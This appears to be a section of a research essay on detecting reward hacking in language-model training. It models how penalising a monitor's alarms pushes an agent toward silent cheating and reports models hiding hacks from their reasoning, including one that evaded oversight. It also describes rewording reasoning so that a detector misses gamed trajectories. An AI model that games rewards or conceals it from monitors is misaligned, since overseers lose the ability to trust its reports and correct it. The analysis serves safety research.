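The hackability theorems don't give the share of trajectories with gaming, and benchmark rates are a poor estimate of it. The 17.2% in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* is an average from games with planted exploits, and it depends on which exploits the designers chose. The share can also change quickly during training. In the maths experiment with gradient fingerprints, it reached 92% by step 20.

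Developers can estimate the share for their own run by labelling a random sample. They can also work backwards from the alarm rate:

share with gaming = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of gaming caught − false-alarm rate)

If the detector flags 20.6% of trajectories, the estimated gaming rate is 20%. The estimate is unreliable when gaming is rare. If the false-alarm rate is actually 6% rather than the assumed 5%, a run with no gaming would appear to have a gaming rate of 1.3%. Both error rates also have to hold for the developers' own trajectories, which is doubtful given how much the results in RH-Detect vary between datasets.

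### When training uses the detector

The hackability theorems don't apply to a detector that only reports what it finds. But if developers subtract its suspicion score from the reward, the result is a new proxy reward that, like an ensemble's combined score, is almost certainly hackable. It may still be a much better proxy than the old one. If the detector reads whole trajectories, the theorems apply to the new reward only when the state includes everything that has happened so far.

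Suppose a coding agent's reward is the share of tests it passes. An honest solution passes 60%, while cheating passes all of them. When the agent cheats, it only sometimes mentions this in its reasoning. A monitor catches every mention, and the developers subtract 0.8 from the reward each time. The starting shares below are invented, and the rest follow from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β.

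| | Honest | Openly cheating | Silently cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| β = 0.25, no monitor penalty | 64.5% | 31.9% | 3.5% |
| β = 0.25, monitor penalty | 93.0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| β = 0.1, no monitor penalty | 14.2% | 77.3% | 8.6% |
| β = 0.1, monitor penalty | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.7% |

In both cases the monitor penalty makes cheating less common overall, but it also makes the monitor less informative. Under stronger optimization, the monitor flags one trajectory in a thousand, although the agent cheats in more than a third of all trajectories.

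*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

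In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, the terms stayed roughly as frequent, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. Counting suspicious words would therefore have shown a large improvement while gaming increased.

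In its report, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It does use the monitors to find and fix weaknesses in training environments, which removes exploits without rewarding the model for hiding them. But some indirect pressure can remain. If developers try ten training setups and keep the one with the fewest alarms, they may select the one whose gaming is hardest to detect.

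Reasoning can also become misleading when training involves no monitor. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described actually solving the problem, possibly because the penalty favours reasoning like the base policy's, which was written for honest solutions. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. TNW (2026) reports that when OpenAI's Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

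Small changes in wording can change a detector's output substantially. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, a language model rewrote the reasoning in 30 gamed trajectories that the detector had caught, without changing any commands. The detector then missed seven of them. In an artificial sequence of tokens, replacing a single token moved the estimated probability of hacking from 0.3% to 87.7%. A policy trained against this detector might therefore lower that estimate without changing what it does.

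Detectors that read activations or gradients avoid some of these problems, since rewording alone may not fool them. But if a detector reads the model being trained, the suspicion score it gives the same response can change as the model's parameters change. The combined score is then no longer a fixed reward function, so Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply. This doesn't make the method safer, because training could change the model's internals in ways that hide the gaming without changing its behaviour. If the detector read a frozen copy of the model instead, the theorem would apply again.

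Limited use of a detector in training can still help. In the gradient fingerprint experiments, researchers sampled rewarded responses from a partly trained model, removed those the method classed as gaming, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Accuracy on maths problems, measured by hint-swapping, rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after fine-tuning on a random selection of rewarded responses. On code it rose from 19.6% to 23.3%, while random selection lowered it to 15.9%.

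The researchers filtered only once, which gave the model little opportunity to adapt to the detector. They also measured success with hint-swapping, which didn't depend on the fingerprints. If they had counted only how many responses the detector still flagged, they couldn't have distinguished a more honest model from one that had become better at avoiding detection.
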